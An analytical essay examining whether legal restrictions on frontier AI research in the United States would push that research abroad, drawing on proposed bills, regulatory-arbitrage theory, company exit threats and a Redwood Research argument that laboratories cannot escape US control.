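# Would restricted AI research move abroad? Evidence from regulatory arbitrage and research flight

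## What the relocation objection says

The relocation objection is a common argument against legal limits on artificial intelligence (AI) research. Proponents argue that if one country bans or slows some of this research, companies and researchers will move it to another, so the first country loses the research without preventing it. People have long raised the same objection to pollution rules, bank regulation and limits on biological experiments.

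In AI, the argument mostly concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. A small number of companies build these systems by training them with very large amounts of compute, meaning chips, data centres and electricity. Training produces a file of numbers, the model's weights, and anyone who has the file and enough chips can run the model. Developers increasingly use their existing systems to help build the next ones. In automated AI research, AI systems do most of the work of designing, running and interpreting experiments. In its extreme form, recursive self-improvement, each model builds a better successor without human involvement. Several of the restrictions that politicians and companies proposed in 2026 target automated AI research.

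### The argument and its gaps

Written out as steps, the objection looks like this:

1. A country restricts some kind of AI research.
2. The work is still worth doing elsewhere.
3. At least one other country permits it.
4. So the work moves there.
5. The restricting country loses both the activity and its influence over the activity.

A company will move restricted research abroad only if the work is worth more than the cost of moving it, and if the company prefers moving it to dropping it or giving the same staff lawful work at home. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) reviews why organisations abandon AI systems or never build them. It sorts the reasons into six groups, one of which covers legal and regulatory concerns. Other reasons include cost and missing expertise. The cases come from many industries, so they give no estimate of how often a frontier laboratory would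 give up a project. Still, a project that stops in one country may not restart in another, and the claim that it will needs separate evidence.

The loss of influence is a further inference, and it holds only if a government's influence depends on where the work happens. Governments also have legal or economic powers that affect conduct outside their territory, such as control over chip exports.

Other countries' permission is not fixed either, since governments choose their rules partly in response to one another. The objection predicts regulatory arbitrage, which means arranging an activity, by place or by legal form, so that a stricter rule does not apply to it. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, argues that states competing over AI have to weigh the risk of arbitrage against the risk of fragmentation, in which national rules diverge. He expects some states to form clubs with common rules,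 but also expects the high stakes to push states towards isolation. If such a club included every country able to host the work, the objection's third step would fail.

In its simplest form, the argument also leaves open how much of the work would move, which could be all of it or a tenth. Research abroad hardly matters if a restriction is meant to spare local residents the noise and power demand of data centres, but even a little could matter a great deal if the aim is to stop anybody from building a system that people cannot control. Working out how much is tolerable in that case takes a separate break-even calculation.

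### The restrictions under discussion in late 2026

At the end of November 2026, the United States had no federal restriction on AI research of the kind the objection addresses. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reported that legislation had largely stalled, but that this could change in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress. The proposed laws differ in what they would stop, and therefore in what a company would have to move abroad to escape them.

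The most sweeping is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. The House version would create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence and pause advanced development until the department had staff and safety rules, as The Standard reported in *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a system that takes at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train. Individuals who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years. The bill would also permanently ban superintelligence, which Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines broadly enough to include a system that only matches human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. Sanders intends to revive the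 bill in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

An earlier Sanders bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), introduced on 25 March, would stop construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to safeguard the public from the dangers of AI. Some states are considering their own permit freezes. *Democrats' AI curbs are the dumbest idea in Washington* (Heffernan, 2026), a column on an investors' site, attacks both the state freezes and the federal proposals.

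In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, a leading AI developer, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but asks for a milder law that would include speed limits on recursive self-improvement. The main limit is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an authority could extend considerably. Until it ended, a company could not use a markedly more capable new model to improve future frontier models, according to the passage quoted in Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması*. Anthropic has promised to observe a 14-day version voluntarily, and has delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks, to January 2027, as Punto Informatico reported in *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*.

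On the same day, Anthropic's main rival, OpenAI, proposed in *People must remain in control of the future* that developers limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), the proposal would set capability thresholds based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, and developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI also disclosed in the proposal that its September pause in training and evaluating its most capable models came at a "real competitive cost".

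A company that regrets a voluntary limit, such as its own 14-day wait, can end it without moving abroad. The limit can still make the company fall behind competitors, as OpenAI describes, but only a legal restriction gives it a reason to relocate.

Congress is unlikely to pass a ban. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reported that President Trump opposes a slowdown and sees AI as a contest with China, and he can veto a bill even if the new majority passes it. The United States is not the only country considering a ban, as *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) described bills in both Washington and London.

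### Four outcomes, and a fifth that is something else

People use the phrase "the research would move abroad" for at least four different events.

A company may move its headquarters, staff and restricted work to another country. Changing only its legal address would not avoid a rule that applied to any work done in the home country.

A company may instead stay where it is and run only the restricted work abroad. Its engineers could rent a foreign data centre and control the training from their existing offices. The home government would lose the activity but could still question the managers, inspect the accounts and fine the firm, so the objection's last step would be only partly true.

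Individual researchers may leave and take their knowledge and skill with them, but they can't take the data centres, and they could take the model weights only by stealing them. How much their departure matters depends on whether someone abroad can give them as much compute as they had before.

All three are research flight, meaning that research or researchers leave a jurisdiction because of a restriction there. In the remaining outcome, replacement by rivals, foreign developers gain ground because of the restriction even though no research or researchers have moved.

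Much of the public argument in 2026 is about foreign laboratories replacing American ones, even when talk of losing AI to other countries suggests relocation. *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (New England Public Media, 2026) quotes Trump's remark on a slowdown that "the only one that is happy about it is China". Amodei rejects a pause for a similar reason, arguing that authoritarian states must not build AI first. Neither man is predicting that an American laboratory will move to China. Evidence about whether companies relocate therefore has little bearing on their claim, which depends on how fast Chinese laboratories would advance on their own.

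A complaint from smaller developers shows that the effect of a restriction depends heavily on whom it binds. David Bellamy, a research scientist at the Institute of Foundation Models, which the United Arab Emirates backs, told the same outlet that his institute's model was about six months behind the best American ones. He feared that an industry-wide freeze would let whoever has the strongest model today dominate the market. Those who expect Chinese firms to overtake American ones assume a freeze that applies only in the United States, whereas Bellamy assumes one that also covers his institute. Both worries can be reasonable, but no single restriction would both let a given rival overtake the leaders and keep it behind them.

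Market exit is different from all four outcomes. A company that withdraws a product from a jurisdiction gives up some customers to avoid a rule about what it may sell them, but its research stays where it was. A threat to withdraw a product is thus poor evidence that a company would move a laboratory, since switching off a service in one country costs far less than rebuilding a research operation in another.

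### The leakage rate

Economists who study climate policy have a measure that turns the objection into a question of degree. The leakage rate is the extra activity abroad that a restriction causes, divided by the activity that it stops at home:

leakage rate = (activity abroad with the restriction − activity abroad without it) ÷ activity stopped at home

Suppose a restriction stops 100 units of research at home. Foreign laboratories did 40 units last year and would have done 50 this year without the restriction. With it, they do 70. The restriction has caused 20 extra units abroad, so the leakage rate is 20 ÷ 100, or 20 per cent, and the world total is 80 units lower than it would have been.

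The figure of 50 is the hard one to estimate because nobody observes it. Someone who compared this year's 70 with last year's 40 would attribute 30 units to the restriction and report a leakage rate of 30 per cent. AI is growing so fast that this error could easily be larger than the true effect, because foreign laboratories will expand whatever the United States does, and a before-and-after comparison counts all of their growth as leakage.

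The rate also combines research flight with replacement by rivals. Of the 20 extra units, a domestic company might run 12 in foreign data centres and foreign competitors might run the other 8. The home government would have some power over the 12 and perhaps none over the 8.

Estimates of leakage also depend on whether "activity" means chips in use, researchers employed or progress in capability. Measured by progress, leakage could even be negative. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers about six or seven months behind American ones, and estimates that they would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow closely. They gain partly from distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If American laboratories released their models later, Chinese developers would have less to learn from, and could run every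 chip they own and still advance more slowly than before. But in the same analysis, limits on compute or on automated research would erase a chunk of the American lead, though probably not all of it.

These estimates are rough. The figure for distillation rests on evidence that the newsletter calls scarce, and American companies have since made their models harder to copy. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that distillers are harvesting 90 to 99 per cent less data. If that held up, Chinese laboratories would already have lost much of what a slowdown would take from them, so a slowdown would hold them back less.

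### Six conditions that govern how much moves

No American laboratory has yet faced a federal restriction of this kind, so any estimate of leakage has to come from other industries and from what is known about AI's inputs. Six conditions make those cases comparable to AI.

The first is the gain from moving, which depends on what the rule takes away and for how long. Having to wait 14 days before a new model can help build its successor is an irritation, but a pause with no end date could put a company out of business. Expected duration matters a lot, because managers who think a pause will last one year will probably wait if moving would take two.

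The cost of fixed plant also affects how footloose an activity is, meaning whether it can relocate at low cost. A company that has sunk billions into a building full of chips and power equipment cannot move it cheaply, but may be quite free to put its next building in another country. A moratorium on new data centres would affect only plant that does not exist yet, so on this count it seems more likely to push activity abroad than a limit on what companies may do in their existing data centres.

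Research can also depend on nearby people and suppliers. A laboratory that hires from nearby firms and relies on specialists who can be on site the same day loses access to both if it moves, even if it takes every employee along. Activities that need only a licence and a bank account lose very little by moving.

The fourth condition is continued access to home customers and money. A company that can do its research abroad and still sell to Americans and raise capital in New York loses little by moving. If the home government lets companies sell in its market only if they obey the research rule everywhere, moving could cost the company most of its revenue.

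Relocation also requires a country willing and able to take the work. A permissive jurisdiction, meaning one that allows or does not police what others restrict, may still lack the necessary electricity or chips. ChinaTalk cites an estimate that the top American laboratories have access to roughly 16 times as much AI compute as their Chinese counterparts, even counting what the Chinese laboratories rent abroad. A country's willingness can also change, as the British bill suggests, and a country that welcomes a foreign laboratory may later want a say in what it does.

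The last condition is the home government's reach abroad, which the American bills address. The data-centre moratorium comes with limits on exporting advanced chips to countries that lack comparable protections, and the superintelligence bill would direct the United States to seek international agreements against such systems worldwide, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Washington can impose export limits by itself, but agreements need the consent of the countries that might otherwise take in the work.

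If no other country is able to host the work, none of it will move, however large the gain from moving. These conditions also matter more for some of the four outcomes than for others. Fixed plant, nearby suppliers and home customers may keep an American company from moving, but they do not stop a foreign rival that has its own from replacing it. To prevent that, a restricting government has to rely on its reach abroad and on whatever its rivals still need from it.

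## The case that restricted AI research would move abroad

People who expect restricted research to leave a country usually start by noting that a finished model is a file, that researchers have published the basic methods for building one, and that anyone with enough money can rent chips. Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, a working paper for the Hoover Institution at Stanford University, makes the argument by comparing AI laboratories with banks. Supervisors have power over a bank because it needs a charter, deposit insurance and access to the central bank. Koonin thinks an AI laboratory has no such ties, so one that found supervision intolerable "could relocate, distribute, or open-source". Open-sourcing is not research flight, because a laboratory can publish a model's weights for anyone to download while its staff stay where they are.

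Koonin accepts that governments can regulate how people use AI, in hiring or medicine for example. He doubts they can regulate its development, largely because compliance would be hard to verify. Inspectors can police nuclear weapons because enrichment plants and reactors are large and leave traces that satellites and air samples can detect. AI training, he argues, leaves no such traces. From the outside, a rented cluster training a model with 70 billion parameters looks the same as one forecasting the weather. If he is right, a country could sign a ban and quietly let the research continue, so companies would always have somewhere to move it.

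That example is small by frontier standards. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text, in the training data. A 70-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, below the 10²⁵ threshold in the Sanders and Casar bill. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) also reaches a more hopeful conclusion than Koonin does. It finds that even on pessimistic assumptions, states could probably verify many international AI agreements without speculative new technology, though some would need major investment in equipment.

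Difficulty of verification also gives laboratories less reason to move. If a government couldn't tell AI training from weather forecasting, a laboratory could break the rule at home. The difficulty therefore mainly supports the objection's third step, that some other country will permit the work, because countries would find it harder to hold one another to a common ban.

Koonin doubts that countries would try very hard. He argues that states keep agreements when they give up little and defect when they would give up a lot, and that giving up AI would mean losing military power, better medicine and faster growth. A country that values AI this highly has good reason to welcome a laboratory that another country has restricted. Tshilidzi Marwala, in United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (2026), compares AI developers to merchants who avoided a king's tax by docking a few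 miles further along the coast, though he names no developer that has moved to avoid regulation. Even *Radical Optionality*, an essay which argues that governments should prepare now to regulate AI later, warns that overly restrictive rules could drive development to places with less oversight.

### What OpenAI told the British government

OpenAI has described how law affects where it works. In December 2024 the British government proposed letting developers train models on copyrighted works unless the owners opted out. OpenAI wanted a broad exception without a general opt-out, and argued for it in its *UK AI and Copyright Consultation Summary* (2025) largely by pointing to other countries. It said that companies make "strategic decisions on where to train models" based on how clear the rules are, how much infrastructure costs and how easy it is to comply. OpenAI credited American copyright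 law with making possible its investment in Stargate, a $500 billion plan for data centres in the United States.

The company argued that talent gathers where developers train models, so under the opt-out scheme AI researchers "will likely flow from the UK into other countries". It also warned of market exit, saying developers would probably "deprioritize the market" if Britain demanded more sensitive disclosures than other countries did. A shorter statement, OpenAI's *Our response to the UK’s copyright consultation* (2025), gives the general principle: "Laws are set by nations but technologies are borderless."

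The UK Government had already accepted the main factual claim in OpenAI's lobbying. It wrote in its consultation document that leading developers train their models outside Britain, in jurisdictions with clearer or more permissive rules, while small British firms that cannot train overseas lose out. *Permission to Learn*, by the British think tank Onward, adds that even London-based Stability AI says it does all its training abroad.

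Stability AI comes closest to the pattern the objection predicts, since it stayed put and ran the legally risky part of its work in another country. OpenAI is an American company that chose not to start training in Britain, so it didn't move any work abroad. It is also unclear how much copyright influenced that choice, because OpenAI's submission lists planning rules for data centres and the price of energy among the other things Britain would have to fix.

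Copyright is also unusually easy to escape, because it applies where the copying takes place. A company can copy works in the United States and sell the resulting model in Britain. OpenAI asked the British government to keep this arrangement, arguing that extending British copyright rules to training abroad would infringe other countries' sovereignty. A government that wanted to stop a kind of research could instead write a law that bound the company and its staff wherever they worked.

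### How companies play governments against one another

Lancieri, Laura Edelson and Stefan Bechtold treat regulation as a game with three moves. First, a government regulates conduct on its own territory. Companies then comply, withdraw from the market, or evade the rule by moving the activity to a country with laxer rules while still hoping to serve customers in the original one. Finally, the government either tolerates the evasion or extends its law to cover what companies do abroad.

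Google avoided liability under European copyright law by scanning books for Google Books in the United States, where it could rely on the fair-use defence, and then offering the service to Europeans. But a government can respond by extending the reach of its laws. After a court ruled that Microsoft did not have to give the FBI emails stored in European data centres, Congress passed the CLOUD Act of 2018, which obliges American companies to produce data under a warrant wherever they keep it.

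The incentives change when companies can also influence foreign governments. If moving saves a company $1 billion, it can give part of that saving to the host country, through taxes and well-paid jobs, in return for loose rules. Both gain, and other countries bear any harm. Lancieri gives the example of Ireland, which attracted technology firms with low taxes and light regulation. The jobs and exports it gained gave it more reason to keep pleasing the industry. Luxembourg and the Netherlands then matched its incentives.

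Where this ends depends on how far countries' preferences diverge and on how much companies gain from offering the same product everywhere. The model has four possible outcomes:

| Outcome | When it arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple local regimes | Countries tolerate some arbitrage, and companies can adapt their products cheaply | Consumer protection |
| International harmonisation | Differences become so costly that governments agree on similar rules | Review of international mergers |
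| Unilateral imposition, or the "Brussels effect" | A large market adopts a strict rule, and companies find it cheaper to follow it everywhere | Apple's switch to USB-C chargers |
| Fragmentation, or "splinternet" | Countries insist on their own rules whatever the loss of scale | Rules on online content |

A laboratory trying to escape a restriction would do best under multiple local regimes, because its home government would tolerate the move. Harmonisation would leave it fewer places to go. Under fragmentation, it could find a permissive jurisdiction but might lose its home customers. Lancieri expects something close to fragmentation for AI, with occasional bursts of cooperation.

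The model therefore does not predict a general flight of laboratories. Lancieri calls evasion "relatively rare", even among firms with digital products, partly because companies know that governments can retaliate. Large physical assets also make evasion more expensive, and a frontier laboratory depends on very large ones. The model does explain why a company might talk about leaving when it does not intend to. If governments believe they are competing for AI, the possibility that a company will leave is enough to win concessions. Lancieri reports that European companies used this competition to make the EU's AI Act friendlier to themselves, and that American companies used it to press California's governor to veto a safety bill.

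### What companies did after warning of an exit

In May 2023 the EU was still drafting its AI Act, which might have classed general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT as "high risk" and made them meet additional safety requirements. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company would try to comply, but "if we can't, we'll cease operating" (Perrigo, 2023, *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Sam Altman Warns*). Two days later he said that OpenAI had "no plans to leave" (DW, *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation*). He had also told Reuters that he had heard the draft was "going to get pulled back". The Decoder's *OpenAI has "no plans" to withdraw from EU, says Sam Altman* (2023) commented that OpenAI had never intended to leave a market of more than 500 million customers to Google.

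The final Act gave general-purpose models their own duties and did not class them all as high risk. Developers must provide some information about their training data and label AI-generated output. Those with the most capable models must also report serious incidents, although Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* shows that how far this duty reaches depends on how the text is interpreted. OpenAI stayed in the EU market, and by 2025 it was discussing the details of the transparency rules with the EU's AI Office. In any case, Altman had threatened only to leave that market, not to move research.

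SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed, came closer to regulating research itself. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to develop. McKay reports in *OpenAI Joins Opposition to California’s AI Safety Bill* that developers would have had to test these models for catastrophic risks before release and be able to shut them down. In August 2024 OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to the bill's sponsor that it would lead "world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state", as quoted in Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*. Kwon predicted that individuals would leave, perhaps only for another American state, and did not say that OpenAI would. California later adopted a milder law, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which imposes transparency and safety obligations on frontier developers and, Koonin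 reports, took effect in 2026. OpenAI has kept its headquarters in San Francisco.

The British case of 2025 has not tested whether restricted AI research would move abroad. The proposal that OpenAI criticised would have loosened copyright law for commercial developers, and the company was warning against loosening it too little. The consultation drew more than 11,500 responses and a sustained campaign against the plan, led by the creative industries. A year after it began, the government had published a progress report but had not enacted the exception (Mishcon de Reya, *Government publishes progress report on copyright and AI*, 2025). OpenAI had told the government that its small research and engineering staff in Britain would be hard to expand if the country became less competitive. That warning concerned future growth, and holding back expansion is much easier than moving an existing laboratory.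 Britain is also in a weak position to resist. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, note that it has neither the United States' direct influence over AI companies nor the EU's power to shape markets.

In June 2026 a column in CounterPunch urged AI companies to move their legal homes and operations "beyond the long reach of Uncle Sam", to governments that would promise not to interfere in return for investment and a reasonable tax rate. Anthropic had announced that the American government, citing national security, had ordered it to suspend access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic did not threaten to move, and later that year it asked Congress for a law. Relocating would also have been a problem under the order, which covered foreign nationals outside the United States too,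 because a company that moved abroad would have been taking its models to the people the government had barred from using them.

### Whether the threats are only rhetoric

None of these episodes ended with an AI company moving a laboratory, which is consistent with Abiri's argument in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). He disputes that regulation drives business away and claims that investment flows towards regulated markets because clear rules reduce uncertainty. OpenAI's submission partly supports this claim, since the company asked Britain for clear and predictable rules as well as permissive ones. Abiri also argues, citing Altman's 2023 warning, that governments and companies use talk of an AI race to justify the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to stay ahead. In his view, when every country reasons this way, each weakens its rules for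 fear of the others and all of them become less safe.

Much of Abiri's argument is about whether rivals would overtake a country that regulates, and part of his evidence can support the other side. He notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months, and concludes that a lead gained through deregulation would not last. But if foreign developers catch up that quickly, a country that restricts its own laboratories could also lose its lead quickly, even if none of those laboratories move abroad.

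The record of empty threats is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the laws were mild. In Lancieri's account, companies compare the burden of a rule with the cost of escaping it. If a transparency law costs a laboratory $50 million a year and the laboratory stays, we learn that it would take more than $50 million a year to make it leave, but not whether it would take $100 million or $100 billion. A ban on training frontier models would prohibit most of what the company does, and nobody has observed how a frontier laboratory responds to that.

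Threats to leave can also distort the record. If a warning persuades legislators to soften a bill, the version that companies would have fled never becomes law, and observers see only the rules that companies could accept. Some technology companies have left markets when the rules became intolerable. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, summarizing their model, cite Google and Meta, which pulled out of China rather than comply with its censorship laws, and Meta and Apple, which delayed or avoided launching their latest AI models in Europe. These were all market exits, though, and none involved moving research.

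It also matters which country companies would be leaving. In the same summary, Lancieri and his co-authors say President Trump's deregulatory order of January 2025 may invite companies to move operations to the United States. Britain likewise complains that developers train in places such as the United States, which already has the largest AI companies and their data centres. Laboratories that left because of a strict American law would be moving away from most of what they have built.

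## The case that frontier AI research cannot easily leave

No American frontier laboratory has yet tried to move abroad, so the US government's response is untested. *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, a 2026 essay from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, argues that the president could easily stop such a move and probably would. If that is right, companies could no longer use the threat of relocation to resist regulation.

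### Why a company could not get its assets out

The essay considers a company that wants to escape American control altogether, whether because of a safety law or a quarrel with the government. Moving its headquarters would not be enough, because if the company still trained its models in data centres belonging to Amazon or Microsoft, the government could enforce the restriction through them. To become independent, the company would have to move its chips, staff, money and intellectual property, including its model weights, out of the United States.

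A frontier company couldn't move its research abroad in secret. Hundreds or thousands of employees would have to coordinate, and large sums would have to cross the border. Smugglers do get AI chips out of the country, but often in batches of a few thousand, and a frontier company would need to move millions. Any cloud provider, bank or shipping firm that helped would also risk prosecution. Model weights could leave unnoticed because they can be copied as a file, but Redwood Research argues that people would become suspicious if a highly capable model appeared abroad without a long training run behind it.

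The president could then block the move without a new law from Congress. American export rules already cover AI chips, and shipping a chip abroad counts as an export even if its owner stays the same. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) also lets the president freeze assets and block transactions involving foreign interests if he finds an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. A court ruling against President Trump's tariffs does not change this, in the author's view, because tariffs are taxes and a freeze is an outright restriction. Nationalising the company would be harder, since the president would need Congress's consent to seize private property.

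A desperate company could abandon its American assets and start again abroad with whatever its people could carry, but Redwood Research thinks it would lose its competitive position unless it was already extremely far ahead. Most of its compute is probably in the United States. Chip manufacturers abroad depend on American equipment and software, so the US government could press them to refuse the company's orders. Nearly every major bank wants to do business in America and would therefore avoid the company. Researchers also could not remember enough to rebuild what they had left behind. Redwood found no good estimates of where every frontier company's compute is, and relies partly on where the big cloud providers have their data centres.

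### Whether Washington can control model weights

Critics of the essay question its claim that taking intellectual property abroad would be illegal, because export controls may not cover model weights. They are right that the published list of controlled items does not include them. The Biden administration added the weights of certain advanced models in January 2025, but the Trump administration declined to enforce the rule, and a new rule formally removed the entry on 19 November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

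However, the Commerce Department cut foreign nationals off from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026 without a listing. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models for everyone within hours. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) writes that the department probably used an "is informed" letter, which notifies a company that it needs an export licence from then on. He calls model weights the "cleanest fit" for export law, but doubts that using a model remotely counts as an export.

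Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more sceptical of the order. The department cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in particular countries, but it barred all foreign nationals and did not say which of those uses the models made possible. IEEPA might not have authorised the order either, because it exempts "informational materials", which arguably include the models and their output. A plaintiff made that argument in a lawsuit filed on 23 June. The government lifted the controls a week later (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

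The legal doubts mostly concern access, and an order against sending the weights themselves abroad would be easier to defend legally. The objection still holds in part, because no listed control currently stops a company from copying its weights to a foreign office. Copying a file takes far less time than moving a data centre, so the government would have to send its letter before the company acted. But a company that got its weights out would still need chips to run the model, and many more to train a better one before competitors overtook it.

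### Headquarters abroad, data centres at home

Frontier companies often rent their chips, so one could move to Europe and keep using American data centres. The move would not free it from the restriction, however, because the US government could order the cloud provider to stop the work.

A company that wants to avoid a restriction has a better chance with the reverse arrangement, in which it keeps its headquarters in the United States and does the restricted work in foreign data centres (the second of the four outcomes set out earlier). American policy makes this easier than moving the headquarters. The November rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes an exclusion for qualifying companies with American headquarters. A laboratory could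 lose that exclusion by moving its headquarters to London. If it stayed in San Francisco, it could still put chips in Malaysia, though the exporter would have to report the shipment.

The essay covers this arrangement in much less detail because it is about whether a company can escape American control, and this company would still be under it. Whether the restriction still applied to the company would depend on the law's reach.

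### New hardware and gradual departure

Critics also point out that if a company can take two years or more to leave, the location of its current chips matters less than where it installs newer ones. Redwood Research answers that the US government could also cut off the supply of new chips, and that even a gradual departure would provoke a substantial backlash.

So far, gradual expansion abroad has not provoked one. *Data center diaspora* (Sunnucks) reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, announced a $15 billion data-centre programme in Malaysia the day after the November midterm elections. Anthropic told prospective investors that it was looking for data centres around the world to "reduce concentration risks" in the United States. Local moratoriums, which Goldman Sachs estimates could delay as many as 45 per cent of planned American data centres, give companies another reason to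 build elsewhere. Staff numbers abroad are growing too. *US AI giants are flocking to London. Here's why* (Constantin, 2026) describes Anthropic and OpenAI racing to expand in the city.

One executive quoted by Sunnucks calls the data-centre trend "diversification, not an exodus", and that seems right for now, since these companies remain American and still depend on American capital, chips and customers. But this objection is harder to answer than the others. Each data centre built abroad makes it easier to leave later, and officials who would block a sudden exit may find no single moment to object to a slow one. The government would still have some control over chips already abroad. The November rule, for instance, can require a new licence if a foreign data centre starts providing large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. Officials could write a similar condition for a departing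 American laboratory, but they have not done so.

### What Washington already lets go

Foreign companies hire from American laboratories without objection from Washington. Critics of the essay cite Mistral, a French developer founded and largely staffed by alumni of Meta and Google DeepMind. Mistral also buys American chips. The essay accepts that staff can probably leave, but argues that they cannot take the intellectual property, the money or enough chips with them. It also predicts that a mass exodus would alarm politicians more than a trickle of departures does.

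So the objection holds for people, and it matters more if a small group with the right knowledge can catch up quickly. Export controls could make the problem worse. Rozenshtein warns that controlling weights would shut out laboratory employees who are neither citizens nor permanent residents, and make it harder to recruit foreign talent. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, go further and claim that a ban on foreign nationals locks most laboratory engineers out of their own models, because up to 70 per cent of technical staff at the leading laboratories were born abroad. But many of those born abroad have since become citizens or permanent residents, whom the June order did not cover, so the share locked out was probably lower. Still, a government that used export controls to keep a company in the country would give some of the company's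 researchers a reason to leave.

The last objection is that a government so determined to keep its lead would not have let Nvidia, the main designer of AI chips, sell to China. The essay treats this as weak evidence that the administration is more permissive than it had assumed, but distinguishes the two cases. Chip sales earn profits and tax revenue at home, and officials can defend them as a way to make other countries rely on American technology. Washington can also tighten chip sales later, whereas it would struggle to bring back a company that had left.

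Events have partly supported that last reply. After approving limited sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, the government tightened its rules again in November. The Commerce Department bureau that issues the rules said the aim was to stop buyers from evading chip restrictions by renting computing power in third countries (BIS, 2026). The claim that a departure would bring America little economic benefit is weaker. If a ban had made a laboratory nearly worthless at home, its American shareholders would gain from letting it leave and would lobby for that.

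### Whether leaving is costly, and whether the government would prevent it

The essay combines two claims. One is that leaving would cost a company a great deal, and the other is that the government would choose to prevent it. Most of the costs turn out to depend on the government's choice:

| What the company needs | If Washington does nothing | If Washington blocks the move |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | It can rent in America for lawful work, but needs data centres abroad for restricted work | It loses access to American data centres and struggles to buy new chips |
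| Staff | It loses those who refuse to emigrate | Individuals can still leave, but without the company's files |
| Money | It can keep its banks and investors | The government freezes its assets, and global banks avoid it |
| Weights and other intellectual property | It can copy them abroad | Copying them becomes a crime, though courts have not settled the law on weights |

A company that left with Washington's consent would mainly face the expense and delay of building data centres elsewhere and persuading its staff to emigrate. Those obstacles could be enough to keep it from leaving if the restriction was mild or likely to be short.

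A severe restriction would also change what a company gave up by leaving. Redwood Research assumes that a company that abandoned its American assets would fall behind the American companies that stayed. But if the law bound all of them, those competitors would also have to stop the restricted work, and none of them could use their American data centres for it. A company facing a long ban might therefore accept losses that it would reject today. It would still lose the income from its lawful products at home, and it would have far fewer chips with which to compete against foreign laboratories.

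Much therefore depends on whether the government would block the move. Redwood Research compares a frontier company's departure to Lockheed Martin announcing a move to Canada, and expects officials, Congress and the public to support stopping the AI company. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called AI dominance a "national security imperative". Redwood Research expects Washington to block moves to allied countries as well, and notes that the US has previously threatened allies to make them enforce chip controls against China.

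The June order is further evidence of Washington's willingness to intervene. An official told Fox Business that Anthropic's handling of vulnerabilities in Fable 5 had led to the controls (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. But both actions limited who could use a product, and neither company was trying to leave.

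Companies may also stay because they fear retaliation. While Anthropic's models were offline, an Austrian minister proposed that the European Union host the company, offering legal certainty, market access and capital. Telegraph India's *Austria calls on European Union to host Anthropic* reported that he did not say how it could move. The Decoder's *EU seeks AI independence as Austria proposes luring Anthropic to Europe* called the plan unrealistic, partly because Trump would probably retaliate and partly because Anthropic is "deeply patriotic".

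All this evidence comes from a government that wants American companies to advance quickly. If Congress instead restricted automated AI research over Trump's veto, he could decline to use his discretionary export controls and emergency powers against a departing laboratory, or grant it a licence to leave. He would probably still block a complete departure, because it would put American technology beyond his control. But he might welcome an American company doing the restricted work in an allied country, since otherwise no American company would be doing it. Redwood Research counts the wish to stay ahead of China as a reason to block departures, but in this case it would be a reason to permit them.

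A later president who supported the restriction would have a stronger motive to block both kinds of move, because either would defeat the law's purpose. A president who opposed it might ask Congress for a repeal, and companies that expected this would have good reason to wait. Congress could also forbid American companies from doing the restricted work abroad, which would leave the president less discretion, though still control over enforcement. The essay's claim that blocking a departure needs no new legislation therefore holds only while the president wants to block it.

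### Companies and countries outside the argument

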